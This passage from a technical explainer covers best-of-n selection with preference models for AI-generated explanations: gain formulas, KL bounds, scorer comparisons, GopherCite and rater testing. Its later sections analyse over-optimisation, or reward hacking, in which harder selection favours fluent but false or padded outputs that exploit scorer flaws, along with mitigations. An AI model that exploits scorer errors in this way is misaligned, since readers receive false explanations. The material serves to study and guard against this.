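All six could easily appear in explanations. To test for padding, a developer could extend B to "Salt lowers the freezing point of water. In other words, water with salt in it freezes at a lower temperature than water without salt." The second sentence adds no information, so the score should not rise. The language model that makes the edits may also smooth the prose, which could itself raise the score. The developer can measure this effect by having the model reword some explanations without adding the feature.

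The same edits can supply training data. He and colleagues left each preferred response unchanged, added one of the superficial features to the rejected response and trained the preference model further on these pairs. On RewardHackBench, which tests whether such features lead a preference model to the wrong choice, RM-Mistral-7B improved from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on an equal amount of ordinary preference data raised the score to 76.2%, so most of the gain came from extra training of any kind. The targeted data helped more on a second test of bias, raising the score from 69.0% to 74.5%, compared with 70.1% for ordinary data. Accuracy on general judging tasks fell by about one point with the targeted data and two with the ordinary data.

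## Choosing among the samples

A preference model scores each candidate, and best-of-n selects the one with the highest score. The gain depends on how many candidates there are, how much they differ in quality and how closely their scores match that quality.

### The algorithm

For each new question, the program takes four steps:

1. It gives the generator the question and the answer that needs explaining, with the same prompt and temperature that produced the candidates people judged.
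2. It draws n explanations independently.
3. It passes each explanation to the preference model, together with the question and answer, and records the score.
4. It returns the explanation with the highest score, breaking ties at random.

A common variation replaces one of the samples with the explanation from greedy decoding, which is often a strong candidate. Another returns nothing when the highest score is below a cut-off. The formulas below assume n independent samples.

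### How much selection should gain

Suppose that quality and score are jointly normal among the candidates for one question. Each then follows a bell curve, and a straight line plus noise relates the two. Let μ be the average quality, σ the standard deviation of quality and ρ the correlation between quality and score. If a candidate's score is z standard deviations above the average for its question, then

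quality = μ + ρσz + noise.

The noise averages zero and is independent of z. Selection depends only on z, so the noise in the selected candidate still averages zero. Writing m(n) for the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution,

expected gain = ρ · σ · m(n).

The table applies this to explanations rated from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points among candidates for the same question.

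| Candidates | m(n) | Gain if ρ = 0.25 | Gain if ρ = 0.5 | Gain if ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 1.88 |

Going from 5 candidates to 64 takes nearly thirteen times as much sampling but only doubles the gain. Doubling the correlation also doubles the gain, so a better preference model choosing from 5 candidates can match a poor one choosing from 64. The largest gains in the table are too high because the calculation assumes a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, while ratings stop at 5.

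The predicted slowdown fits a recent experiment well. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models mark answers to medical and science questions against a checklist written for each question. Choosing the highest-scoring of 4 answers raised the average grade by 7.8 points over a single answer, and choosing from 40 raised it by 17.2. Multiplying 7.8 by m(40)/m(4) gives a prediction of 16.4 for 40 answers. An explanation project should probably expect smaller gains, because the model that graded the chosen answers in this experiment also used checklists.

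A perfect scorer has a correlation of 1, so a scorer with correlation ρ should achieve a fraction ρ of the perfect scorer's gain, whatever n is. Landesberg measured both the correlation and the fraction for five judges choosing among four chatbot responses to each of about 500 prompts.

| Judge | Correlation within prompts | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 69% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 44% |
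| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.23 | 19% |

The two columns never differ by more than six points. But the four responses came from different models and system prompts, so they probably varied more than samples from one generator would. In a pilot with four fresh samples from a single generator, selection achieved only 2% of the possible gain. The pilot's 24 prompts were too few for a reliable estimate, but the low result is a good reason to measure the correlation on the project's own candidates.

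A developer can estimate the gain from a small pilot before building anything larger. People rate several candidates for each of perhaps 100 questions, and the developer calculates how much the average rating rises per standard deviation of score among candidates for the same question. This slope equals ρσ. Random noise in the ratings makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because noise increases the measured spread of quality and lowers the measured correlation by the same factor. Multiplying the slope by m(n) gives the expected gain for any n, but the estimate becomes less reliable as n grows, because more of the selected candidates have scores that were rare in the pilot.

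The formula measures the gain over a random sample, but a system without selection would usually return the greedy explanation. If that explanation is half a standard deviation better than the average sample, choosing among 5 samples improves on it only when the correlation is above 0.43. With 64 samples, the correlation only has to exceed 0.21.

### How far selection moves the output

The KL divergence between the selected explanations and the generator's own has a simple formula. Rank every explanation the generator could write by its score, and let u be the share of the generator's output that scores below a given candidate. For a single random sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the highest-scoring of n samples, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density, or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the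 highest of n, log u averages −1/n, so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives a divergence of 0.81 for 5 candidates, 1.84 for 16 and 3.17 for 64. For large n, each further unit of divergence takes about 2.7 times as many candidates. The preference model's accuracy doesn't appear in the formula, so a scorer that ranks explanations by something irrelevant produces the same divergence as a perfect one.

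The formula is exact only if no two candidates can share a score, but a language model can write the same text twice. Several papers treated the formula as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is an upper bound. The paper's counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs. Its divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, but the formula gives 3.17 for 64 candidates and keeps growing as candidates are added.

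The formula is nearly exact when repeats are unlikely. If no single text has a probability above δ, it overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With 64 candidates and a δ of one in a million, the error is at most 0.008. Long explanations sampled at a normal temperature should easily meet this condition. One-sentence explanations sampled at a low temperature may not, since an explanation like B, "Salt lowers the freezing point of water", could appear several times in 64 samples. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound in a different way and extends it to other measures of divergence.

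Beirami and colleagues also show that the selected output beats a fresh sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 83% for 5 candidates. That limit assumes the output with the higher score wins. Under the normal model, with a correlation of 0.5 between score and quality, the selected explanation has higher quality than a fresh sample about 66% of the time.

### Ways of scoring the same candidates

The fairest way to compare scorers is to give them the same candidates. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) did this with sets of five answers to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three generators.

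| Way of choosing | GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2024 | Phi-4-reasoning, AIME 2025 | Qwen3-30B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 79.2 | 64.0 | 86.0 |
| Generator's own certainty | 81.7 | 63.1 | 87.5 |
| Public preference model (70B) | 85.4 | 70.4 | 89.4 |
| Generator prompted as judge | 85.4 | 72.9 | 88.1 |
| Majority vote | 88.1 | 76.7 | 88.8 |
| Perfect selector | 91.3 | 85.0 | 92.7 |

The margins of error are one to three points, so the top few methods are hard to tell apart in the last column. Selecting by the generator's certainty, which measures how strongly it favoured particular tokens at each step, did barely better than chance. The related likelihood baseline did much better on GPT-3's explanations, where it nearly always chose the greedy one, but none of the five answers here was greedy.

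A scorer can beat random choice and still lose to greedy decoding. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave ten judge models and several preference models one greedy response and nine samples for each task, with tasks covering maths, coding and following instructions. On their scale, 0 is the quality of the greedy response and 1 is perfect selection.

| Way of choosing | Average result |
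|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.193 |
| Best judge with about 8 billion parameters | 0.039 |
| Best preference model | 0.113 |
| Best judge with 70 billion parameters | 0.177 |

The best preference model improved on random choice by 0.306, but nearly two-thirds of that gain only made up for the samples being worse than the greedy response. Four of the ten judges did worse than greedy decoding. Results were best on instruction following and mostly negative on code. Of the three tasks, instruction following is probably the closest to explaining.

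Judges generally did better comparing responses in pairs than rating each one from 1 to 5, because they gave too many responses top marks when rating. But comparing every pair of n responses takes n(n − 1)/2 calls, which is 45 for ten responses and 2,016 for 64. When Landesberg accounted for the tokens used, comparing every pair among four responses did worse than scoring each one separately. A preference model scores each response only once, so it is more practical for large n.

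Majority vote was the strongest simple method in both comparisons. In Komiyama and colleagues' tests, it clearly beat the preference model for two of the three generators, and Zhou and colleagues found no judge that reliably beat it on maths. Majority vote can't be used directly on explanations, because two good explanations seldom have the same wording. One substitute is minimum Bayes risk decoding, in which a judge grades each candidate using the other candidates as references, and the program returns the one with the best average grade. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2024) reports that this method substantially outperformed greedy decoding and best-of-n with a judge that saw no references on chatbot tasks.

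For the salt question, agreement would count against C, since A and B both attribute the melting to a lower freezing point and only C mentions released heat. But if most of the generator's samples repeated C's misconception, agreement would select an explanation that contains it. Agreement also gives no reason to prefer A to B for a beginner, whereas a preference model can learn that preference from the judgements.

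The two kinds of evidence can be combined. In *Majority of the Bests*, Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) repeatedly resampled the candidates, applied best-of-n to each resample and returned the answer that won most often. This beat ordinary best-of-n in 25 of 30 setups. The method requires short final answers that can be counted. An explanation project could adapt it by grouping candidates by the cause they name, finding the group that wins most often and returning the highest-scoring explanation in that group, though none of these studies tested this.

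For GPT-3's explanations, having humans pick the best sample worked much better than every other method. A single person's choice would fall short of that result, because one person's judgement is also an imperfect measure of what other readers would prefer. If a rater's judgement has a correlation of 0.6 with other readers' average view, that rater choosing alone achieves about 60% of the possible gain.

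The studies from 2025 and 2026 tested maths, code and chatbot answers, not explanations, and they used public preference models rather than models trained on judgements of the generator's own output. A project should therefore run its own comparison on a few hundred questions, with the greedy explanation and a prompted judge as baselines.

### Selecting outputs or training the generator

Developers can also train the generator on the same scores with reinforcement learning. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the usual training objective is to maximise

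average score − τ · KL,

where τ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original generator. The ideal result multiplies the original probability of each explanation by exp(score/τ) and rescales the total to 1. With τ = 1, an explanation that scores one point higher than another becomes 2.7 times as likely relative to it as before. This is why training, unlike best-of-n, depends on the size of score differences.

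Beirami and colleagues cite several experiments in which best-of-n selection matched or beat reinforcement learning on the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for win rate among methods that sample from a fixed generator and score the results. The proof requires the preference model to favour the truly better sample in most pairs of typical samples. An earlier analysis found best-of-n suboptimal, but it measured average quality on a numerical scale, which pairwise judgements do not directly measure. In both analyses, too large an n can reduce quality.

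Training may still be the better option for a particular project despite these two results. It can make a generator often write a kind of explanation that it used to write once in a thousand attempts, and it removes the need to keep drawing extra samples. In the minimum Bayes risk study, researchers trained generators on the outputs that selection had favoured. The trained generators' greedy responses were generally as good as the responses selected from the original generators' samples.

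But training doesn't always clearly help. Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against judges' scores, and it then earned 24% to 29% of the available marks on a set of medical questions and 30% to 35% on a set of science questions. In their separate experiments on selection, the untrained model's single answers earned 26% and 37%. The settings may have differed, so this doesn't prove that training was useless, but the scores show no gain like the one from selection.

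The two uses also require different qualities in a scorer. When Zhang and colleagues' stronger judge gave ratings from 0 to 10 instead of true-or-false verdicts, its judgements became less accurate, yet training on the ratings produced better generators in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings produce fewer ties, and a group of answers with the same score provides no training signal.

It makes sense to start with selection, because it needs no change to the generator and the developer can alter n or replace the preference model at any time. It also shows whether the scores are good enough to train on.

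### GopherCite

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed early comparison of selection and training with the same preference model. It describes GopherCite, a system DeepMind built from the 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher. GopherCite sent each question to Google Search, read the results and wrote an answer with a word-for-word quotation from one of the pages.

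Raters saw two answers to the same question, each with its quotation, and answered three questions:

- Is the answer plausible, meaning a reasonable reply in a conversation?
- Is it supported, meaning that the quotation is enough to convince the rater that the whole answer is true?
- Which of the two answers is better, if either?

The instructions told raters to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false or needed any further information. The researchers kept only raters who agreed with the researchers' own preferences on 85% of a set of test items.

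The researchers first trained the generator on answers that raters had marked as both plausible and supported. Gopher had written these answers from a few examples in its prompt, so the researchers didn't have to pay people to write them. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter preference model on 33,242 rated pairs to predict which answer raters preferred and whether they found each answer plausible and supported. Like the raters, the model received the quotation but not the rest of the page.

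The table gives the percentage of answers that raters found both plausible and supported. The factual questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and the explanatory ones from "Explain Like I'm Five".

| System | 115 factual questions | 121 explanatory questions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, first answer | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9 | 46.3 |
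| Imitation only, best of 64 | 80.0 | 57.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, reranked | 74.8 (best of 64) | 66.9 (best of 16) |

Reranking 64 answers raised the result by 29.6 points on factual questions and 21.5 on explanatory ones. Reinforcement learning with the same preference model added only about 10 points on each. The 90% margins of error are six to eight points, so reranking clearly did better than reinforcement learning on factual questions, but its advantage on explanatory ones is less certain.

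Part of the advantage of selection came from the search results. The program took the pages in turn and showed the generator a different one for each sample, so best-of-64 also chose among sources. The candidates therefore varied more than they would with repeated sampling from one prompt, and selection should help less in an explanation system without a search engine.

Combining the two methods helped on explanatory questions but not on factual ones. Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had made the generator's answers less varied, so there was less to gain from choosing among them. They had also used more explanatory questions than factual ones during reinforcement learning. The 66.9% is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose 16 as the number of candidates after comparing several values on the same questions.

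Raters also approved of GopherCite's answers more often than they preferred them in direct comparisons. On the factual questions, they preferred GopherCite's best-of-64 answers to the dataset's own answers and source passages 49.5% of the time, counting ties as half. They judged the dataset's answers and passages plausible and supported 83.5% of the time. On explanatory questions, the best version of GopherCite won 42.9% of comparisons against the highest-voted Reddit answers that included a link.

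The preference model's scores also determined when the system replied "I don't know". When the system withheld the lowest-scoring 30% of answers, more than 90% of the remaining factual answers and more than 80% of the explanatory ones were plausible and supported. Cut-offs based on the generator's likelihood did worse. The separate judgements of each answer may have given scores for different questions the shared zero point that a single cut-off needs.

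None of this made the answers more truthful on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% were true and informative, compared with 21.2% for Gopher without quotations. When only truth was counted, GopherCite scored 22.4% and Gopher 31.0%. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The raters' comments suggest that they knew such answers were false but were asked to judge whether the quotation supported them. The rating form described earlier guards against this with a separate question about whether an explanation is true.

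### Testing the gain with fresh raters

In the final test, people who took no part in training should compare the selected explanation with the greedy one, on questions the project hasn't used before. As before, the program randomises the order and hides how it chose each explanation. The preference model's scores can't show that selection worked, because selection raises them by design. Developers choose n, the prompt and the preference model before the test, since trying several versions on the test questions and reporting the best would exaggerate the gain.

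If selection makes no difference, each explanation should win half of the comparisons. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate p with the usual 5% significance level, the test needs about

N = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

comparisons. For p = 0.55, the top of the fraction is 0.980 + 0.418 = 1.398. Dividing by 0.05 gives 27.96, and squaring that gives about 780.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
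|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 65% | 85 |

At the earlier budget's 26 cents each, 780 comparisons would cost about $200. If the selected explanation won 55% of them, the 95% confidence interval would be about 51.5% to 58.5%.

Questions where selection returns the greedy explanation need no rater and count as ties. Wiegreffe and colleagues' filter had replacement rates of 62% and 36%, so finding 780 questions with two different explanations would take about 1,250 or 2,150 questions. If the selected explanation wins 55% of the comparisons on those 780, its win rate over all questions is 53% or 52%, with each tie counted as half a win. A report should give both the win rate among replaced explanations and the rate over all questions, because the second describes what readers of the finished system will experience.

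Several ratings of the same pair don't count as independent comparisons. If k people judge each pair and their judgements correlate at c, each pair counts as k/(1 + (k − 1)c) independent comparisons. With three raters and a correlation of 0.3, each pair counts as 1.9, so the test needs about 420 pairs, or 1,250 judgements. The 300 pairs with three raters each in the earlier budget could detect a win rate of about 56%.

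The earlier rating form also works for this test. For some questions, it helps to include a third explanation, the longest of the n candidates. If the longest candidate beats the greedy explanation as often as the preference model's choice does, the developer could have achieved the same gain by selecting for length alone.

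## When selecting harder makes explanations worse

Over-optimisation begins when drawing more candidates keeps raising the score of the explanation that best-of-n returns but makes the explanation itself worse. Some papers call this reward hacking. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

### One bad candidate in a hundred

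Suppose that 1 candidate in 100 is fluent but false, like C, the hand-warmer explanation of why salt melts ice, and that the preference model scores every such candidate above all the sound ones. The selected explanation will then be false if any of the n candidates is of this kind. The chance of drawing at least one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 5% for 5 candidates, 47% for 64 and 92% for 256.

The table shows how this affects average quality on a scale from 1 to 5. The false explanations have a quality of 1. The others follow the normal model used earlier to predict the gain from selection, with an average quality of 3, a standard deviation of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.5 between score and quality.

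| Candidates | Chance of a false winner | Average quality | Average quality without the false candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.98 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 5% | 3.34 | 3.47 |
| 8 | 8% | 3.37 | 3.57 |
| 16 | 15% | 3.30 | 3.71 |
| 64 | 47% | 2.54 | 3.94 |
| 256 | 92% | 1.24 | 4.13 |

Quality peaks at 8 candidates, and best-of-64 does worse than picking at random. If only 1 candidate in 1,000 were of this kind, quality would peak at about 50 candidates.

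Ordinary accuracy tests would probably miss the fault. Only 2% of random pairs include one of the false candidates, so ranking all of those pairs wrongly lowers held-out accuracy by at most 2 points, well within the margin of error of a 300-comparison test. But best-of-64 picks a candidate from the top 1% of scores nearly half of the time. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) criticise the usual measures of preference models for averaging over candidates that selection almost never returns.

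### Why ordinary noise is less dangerous

In the last column of the table, the preference model makes plenty of errors, but quality keeps rising, only more and more slowly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, explain why. If a score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected quality of a candidate is

average quality + (score − average score) · V / (V + E),

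where V is the variance of quality and E is the variance of the noise. With a correlation of 0.5, the fraction is 0.25, so each extra point of score brings a quarter of a point of quality. The winner is worse than its score suggests, but a higher score never means lower expected quality.

The result depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Suppose a good explanation is one point better than a poor one, and both get the same very high score. The poor one's error must then be one point larger. The table shows how many times rarer the larger error is under three distributions, each in its standard form.

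| Distribution of errors | An error of 6 compared with 5 | An error of 51 compared with 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 245 times rarer | More than 10²¹ times rarer |
| Laplace | 2.7 times rarer | 2.7 times rarer |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1.9 times rarer | 1.08 times rarer |

If scoring errors are normally distributed, an extreme score is overwhelming evidence of quality. With Laplace errors, the evidence stops getting stronger as scores rise, so the quality of the selected explanation levels off. With errors from a heavy-tailed t distribution, an extreme score is hardly evidence at all, and quality eventually falls back to that of a random candidate. Gui and colleagues prove all three results for quality on a bounded scale.

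They also prove that normally distributed errors can push the selected candidate's quality below that of a random choice if the errors are largest on poor candidates, because the highest scores then belong mostly to poor candidates. In one simulation where quality fell for this reason, the scores still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly. Preference models for explanations could plausibly have this problem, because raters who miss an error and raters who notice it give opposite judgements of the same false explanation.

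### The first measurements

In the 2020 experiment where selection by ROUGE peaked early, Stiennon and colleagues drew up to 2,048 summaries per post. Their most dramatic result came from reinforcement learning. As they trained generators harder against an early preference model, people liked the summaries more at first and then less, until the model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. One of those generators had a KL divergence of 250 from its starting point, whereas best-of-2,048 sampling gives a divergence of only 6.6. The result therefore shows how bad over-optimisation can get, but it is a poor guide to how much of it best-of-n is likely to cause.

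The same study found that the larger preference model was biased toward longer summaries, which selection could exploit. When an edit both improved and shortened a summary, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the model preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the whole curve in 2022. This would have taken far too many human judgements, so a preference model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions. The researchers trained smaller preference models on those labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and used them for selection. They then checked the winners' scores from the large model. For best-of-n, the gain followed

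gain = d · (α − β · d), where d = √KL.

The constant α is the rate at which quality rises at first. The constant β determines how strongly over-optimisation then lowers it, and Gao and colleagues attribute this decline mainly to texts unlike those in the preference model's training data. Quality peaks where the slope α − 2βd is zero, at d = α/2β, and the gain there is α²/4β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

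The peak is broad. Take α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen only to make the arithmetic easy:

| Candidates | KL divergence | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

Choosing from sixteen candidates gives 90% of the largest possible gain, and going well past the peak loses little of that gain. The fall is much gentler than in the hand-warmer example, but the curve is an average over many prompts, so there may be steep falls on a few of them.

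Larger preference models had a smaller β, so selection could be harder before it made explanations worse. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, preference models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. Explanations from a larger generator improved less with selection, but their quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence as those from a smaller one.

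This method's weakness is that it treats the large model's scores as the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect failures in which the labels differ from what people want. For explanations, those failures may be the most important. If raters believe the hand-warmer explanation, a preference model that selects it every time has predicted their judgements perfectly.

### How much more data helps

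A preference model trained on more judgements should withstand harder selection. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit on how much. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in average quality is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of quality and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given question. The gain therefore grows as the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL budget or, roughly, the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

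The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The qualities of different responses are independent draws from one normal distribution.
- Each response is relevant to a question with probability p, independently of the others.
- Whoever chooses the pairs doesn't know the qualities or the future question.
- The original generator doesn't favour better responses.

The judgements may be noisy, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which on average at most 2pM are relevant to the question. Because qualities are independent, the comparisons give no information about any other response. At most, they can identify the best of those 2pM, and the expected maximum of n normal draws grows as √(log n). Aouad and colleagues construct cases that come within a factor of about √2 of the limit when both budgets are large.

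Suppose that every response is relevant to every question, so p = 1, and that the amount of data limits the gain. Going from 5,000 to 50,000 comparisons raises the logarithm from 9.21 to 11.51, which raises the bound by about 12% (√(11.51/9.21) = 1.12). At the earlier budget's 26 cents per comparison, that would cost about $11,500. If only 1 response in 1,000 is relevant, the same increase in data raises the bound by 39%, and with 5,000 comparisons the data limits the gain from about 29 candidates onward.

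If the independence assumption were literally true, preference models would be useless, since they score explanations that nobody has compared by using features those explanations share with ones people have compared. The theorem is more useful for understanding the shape of the curve than for calculating n for a project. It also bounds only the best achievable gain, so we can't use it to predict when a particular preference model will start to fail.

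The experiment tested how the highest quality that best-of-n reaches depends on M, the number of training comparisons. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons judged by a 70-billion-parameter preference model. They then recorded the highest average quality that best-of-n reached at any n on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For the smallest model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation across ten training sets, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M.

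The evidence for the square root is weaker, since a curve based on log M explained 99.0%. The abstract reports fits of 97% to 99%, but these come from runs with no noise added to the large model's preferences. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the fits were between 94.7% and 96.3%, and log M did slightly better for the smallest model. The qualities of real responses also weren't normally distributed. The practical conclusion, that each tenfold increase in data brings a modest gain, holds for either curve. No people judged the results. Each larger training set also covered more prompts, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more judgements from the benefit of more varied prompts.

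### Making the scores more cautious

One way to protect against over-optimisation is to score explanations with several preference models, called an ensemble, and distrust scores on which they disagree. Suppose five scoring layers, each trained on a different sample of the judgements, score explanation A between 1.7 and 2.0 and explanation C between −0.2 and 3.9. C may have the higher average, but ranking candidates by their lowest score selects A. This works only if the models make different mistakes. If most raters believed C, all five will probably score it highly. Aouad and colleagues list ensembles among the methods that can reduce over-optimisation, but the title of a 2023 study they cite, by Eisenstein and colleagues, says that ensembles "do not eliminate" it.

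Another approach lowers the scores of unfamiliar texts. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict the preference model's internal representation of ordinary samples from the generator. The network predicts badly on texts unlike those samples, so its error measures how unfamiliar a text is. The program subtracts a multiple of this error from each candidate's score before choosing the winner. Computing the penalty takes about as much computation as scoring the candidate again, and the training samples need no human judgements.

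The researchers used a 3-billion-parameter Llama generator and a small public preference model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and then at n = 512. They trained the penalty only on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Test | Preference model alone | Preference model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
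| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the fall on GSM8K. On the other two tests, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the preference model worked best, so using the preference model made results worse.

In one example, a problem asks for the difference in how much laundry two people do, and the answer is 100 pounds. Out of 1,000 candidates, the preference model's top choice was a long, numbered solution that confused one person's laundry with another's and arrived at 50. The penalty moved it down to 996th, but Yu and colleagues think this was probably because the solution also left out the required answer format. Explanations seldom have a required format, so the penalty may work less well on them. It also can't screen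 out a misconception that the generator often repeats, because that misconception is familiar. And the penalty could exclude a very good explanation because it is unusual.

### Making the selection less extreme

A developer can instead keep the scores but not always choose the highest-scoring candidate. Soft best-of-n picks a candidate at random, using the exponential weights described earlier for reinforcement learning. This helps only a little against large scoring errors. With τ = 1, a candidate that the preference model over-scores by five points gets e⁵, or about 148, times the weight it should.

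Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, propose a rule whose weights grow only in proportion to the score. It multiplies the generator's original probability for each explanation by

max{0, (score − λ) / β}.

The developer chooses β, and the program calculates the cut-off λ that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the generator writes only the four salt explanations, each equally often, and their scores are 1.9 for A, 1.6 for C, 0.4 for B and −1.2 for D. With β = 1, the rule returns A 48% of the time, C 41%, B 11% and D never. With β = 0.1, it returns A 87.5% of the time and C otherwise. With β = 0.05, it always returns A, as best-of-n would once A is among the candidates.

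The program estimates λ from a set of samples, then accepts or rejects candidates at random according to their weights. For any fixed β, the rule guarantees a minimum average quality that doesn't fall as n grows. This guarantee assumes that the preference model's squared error is small on ordinary samples. The best β also depends on quantities that a developer usually doesn't know.

Huang and colleagues compared the two rules on three sets of maths and science questions with four preference models, using up to 8,192 candidates. Their new rule had the higher average in 8 of 12 cases, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. It helped most with poor preference models. With the smallest, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6% compared with a single sample, while the new rule raised it by 0.9%. The comparison favours the new rule, because the researchers used its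 best β but didn't look for the best n for best-of-n.

Sriraman and Block offer a much simpler rule, picking at random from the top-scoring fraction of the candidates. Suppose the program in the hand-warmer example draws 256 candidates and picks one of the top 32. About 2.6 of the 256 are false, and all of them are in the top 32, so the chance of returning a false explanation is 8% instead of 92%. Average quality is 3.46, higher than best-of-n reaches at any n in that example. The chance stays at 8% if the program draws more candidates and still picks from the top eighth. The developer still has to choose the fraction. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice where n doesn't need to grow.

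### Checking the top of the ranking

The rules above apply whether or not over-optimisation is happening, but Gui and colleagues test for it directly. People or an automatic checker judge the candidates for a sample of questions, and the developer plots average quality against score rank. Drawing more candidates can lower the average quality of best-of-n only if this curve turns down somewhere, and a downturn in the top 1% of ranks starts to matter at around 100 candidates.

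A single pool of judged candidates gives the result for every smaller n. If each question has k candidates and r(j) is the average quality at rank j, counted from the lowest score, best-of-n has an average quality of

Σ r(j) · C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(k, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that the candidate at rank j has the highest score among n drawn from the pool. Suppose that eight candidates per question have average ratings of 2.6, 2.8, 2.9, 3.1, 3.2, 3.4, 3.6 and 3.0, from the lowest score to the highest. The top-scoring candidate is worse than the next two, and this limits n:

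| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 3.08 | 3.23 | 3.26 | 3.24 | 3.20 | 3.14 | 3.08 | 3.00 |

The best value of n here is 3. The pool can only be used to test values of n up to its own size, so a curve still rising at n = 8 is no evidence that n = 64 is safe.

Gui and colleagues applied the test to 13 public preference models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 candidates per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of the ranking was better than average. The six exceptions were all in writing code. One model's selections were most accurate with 2 candidates and had lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by 32. Three other models did worse than a random choice from the start, and selecting the best of 32 lowered their accuracy by between 7.6 and 17.1 points.

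The researchers then used half of the prompts to decide whether to limit n, and the other half to measure the effect. Compared with best-of-32, the limits raised accuracy by 0.85 points over all 65 combinations and by 9.2 points on the six failures. A softened selection rule based on ranks gained about as much on those six. Ordinary pairwise accuracy predicted where a limit would help nearly as well as the new test did, so low held-out accuracy is also a sign that a limit may help.

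These failures are much rarer than those in Yu and colleagues' experiments, which used a weaker preference model and up to 512 candidates. A preference model trained on a few thousand judgements of explanations might fail rarely, or as often as Yu and colleagues' model did. Training on output from the same generator it selects from is an advantage, but it has seen far less data than most public models.

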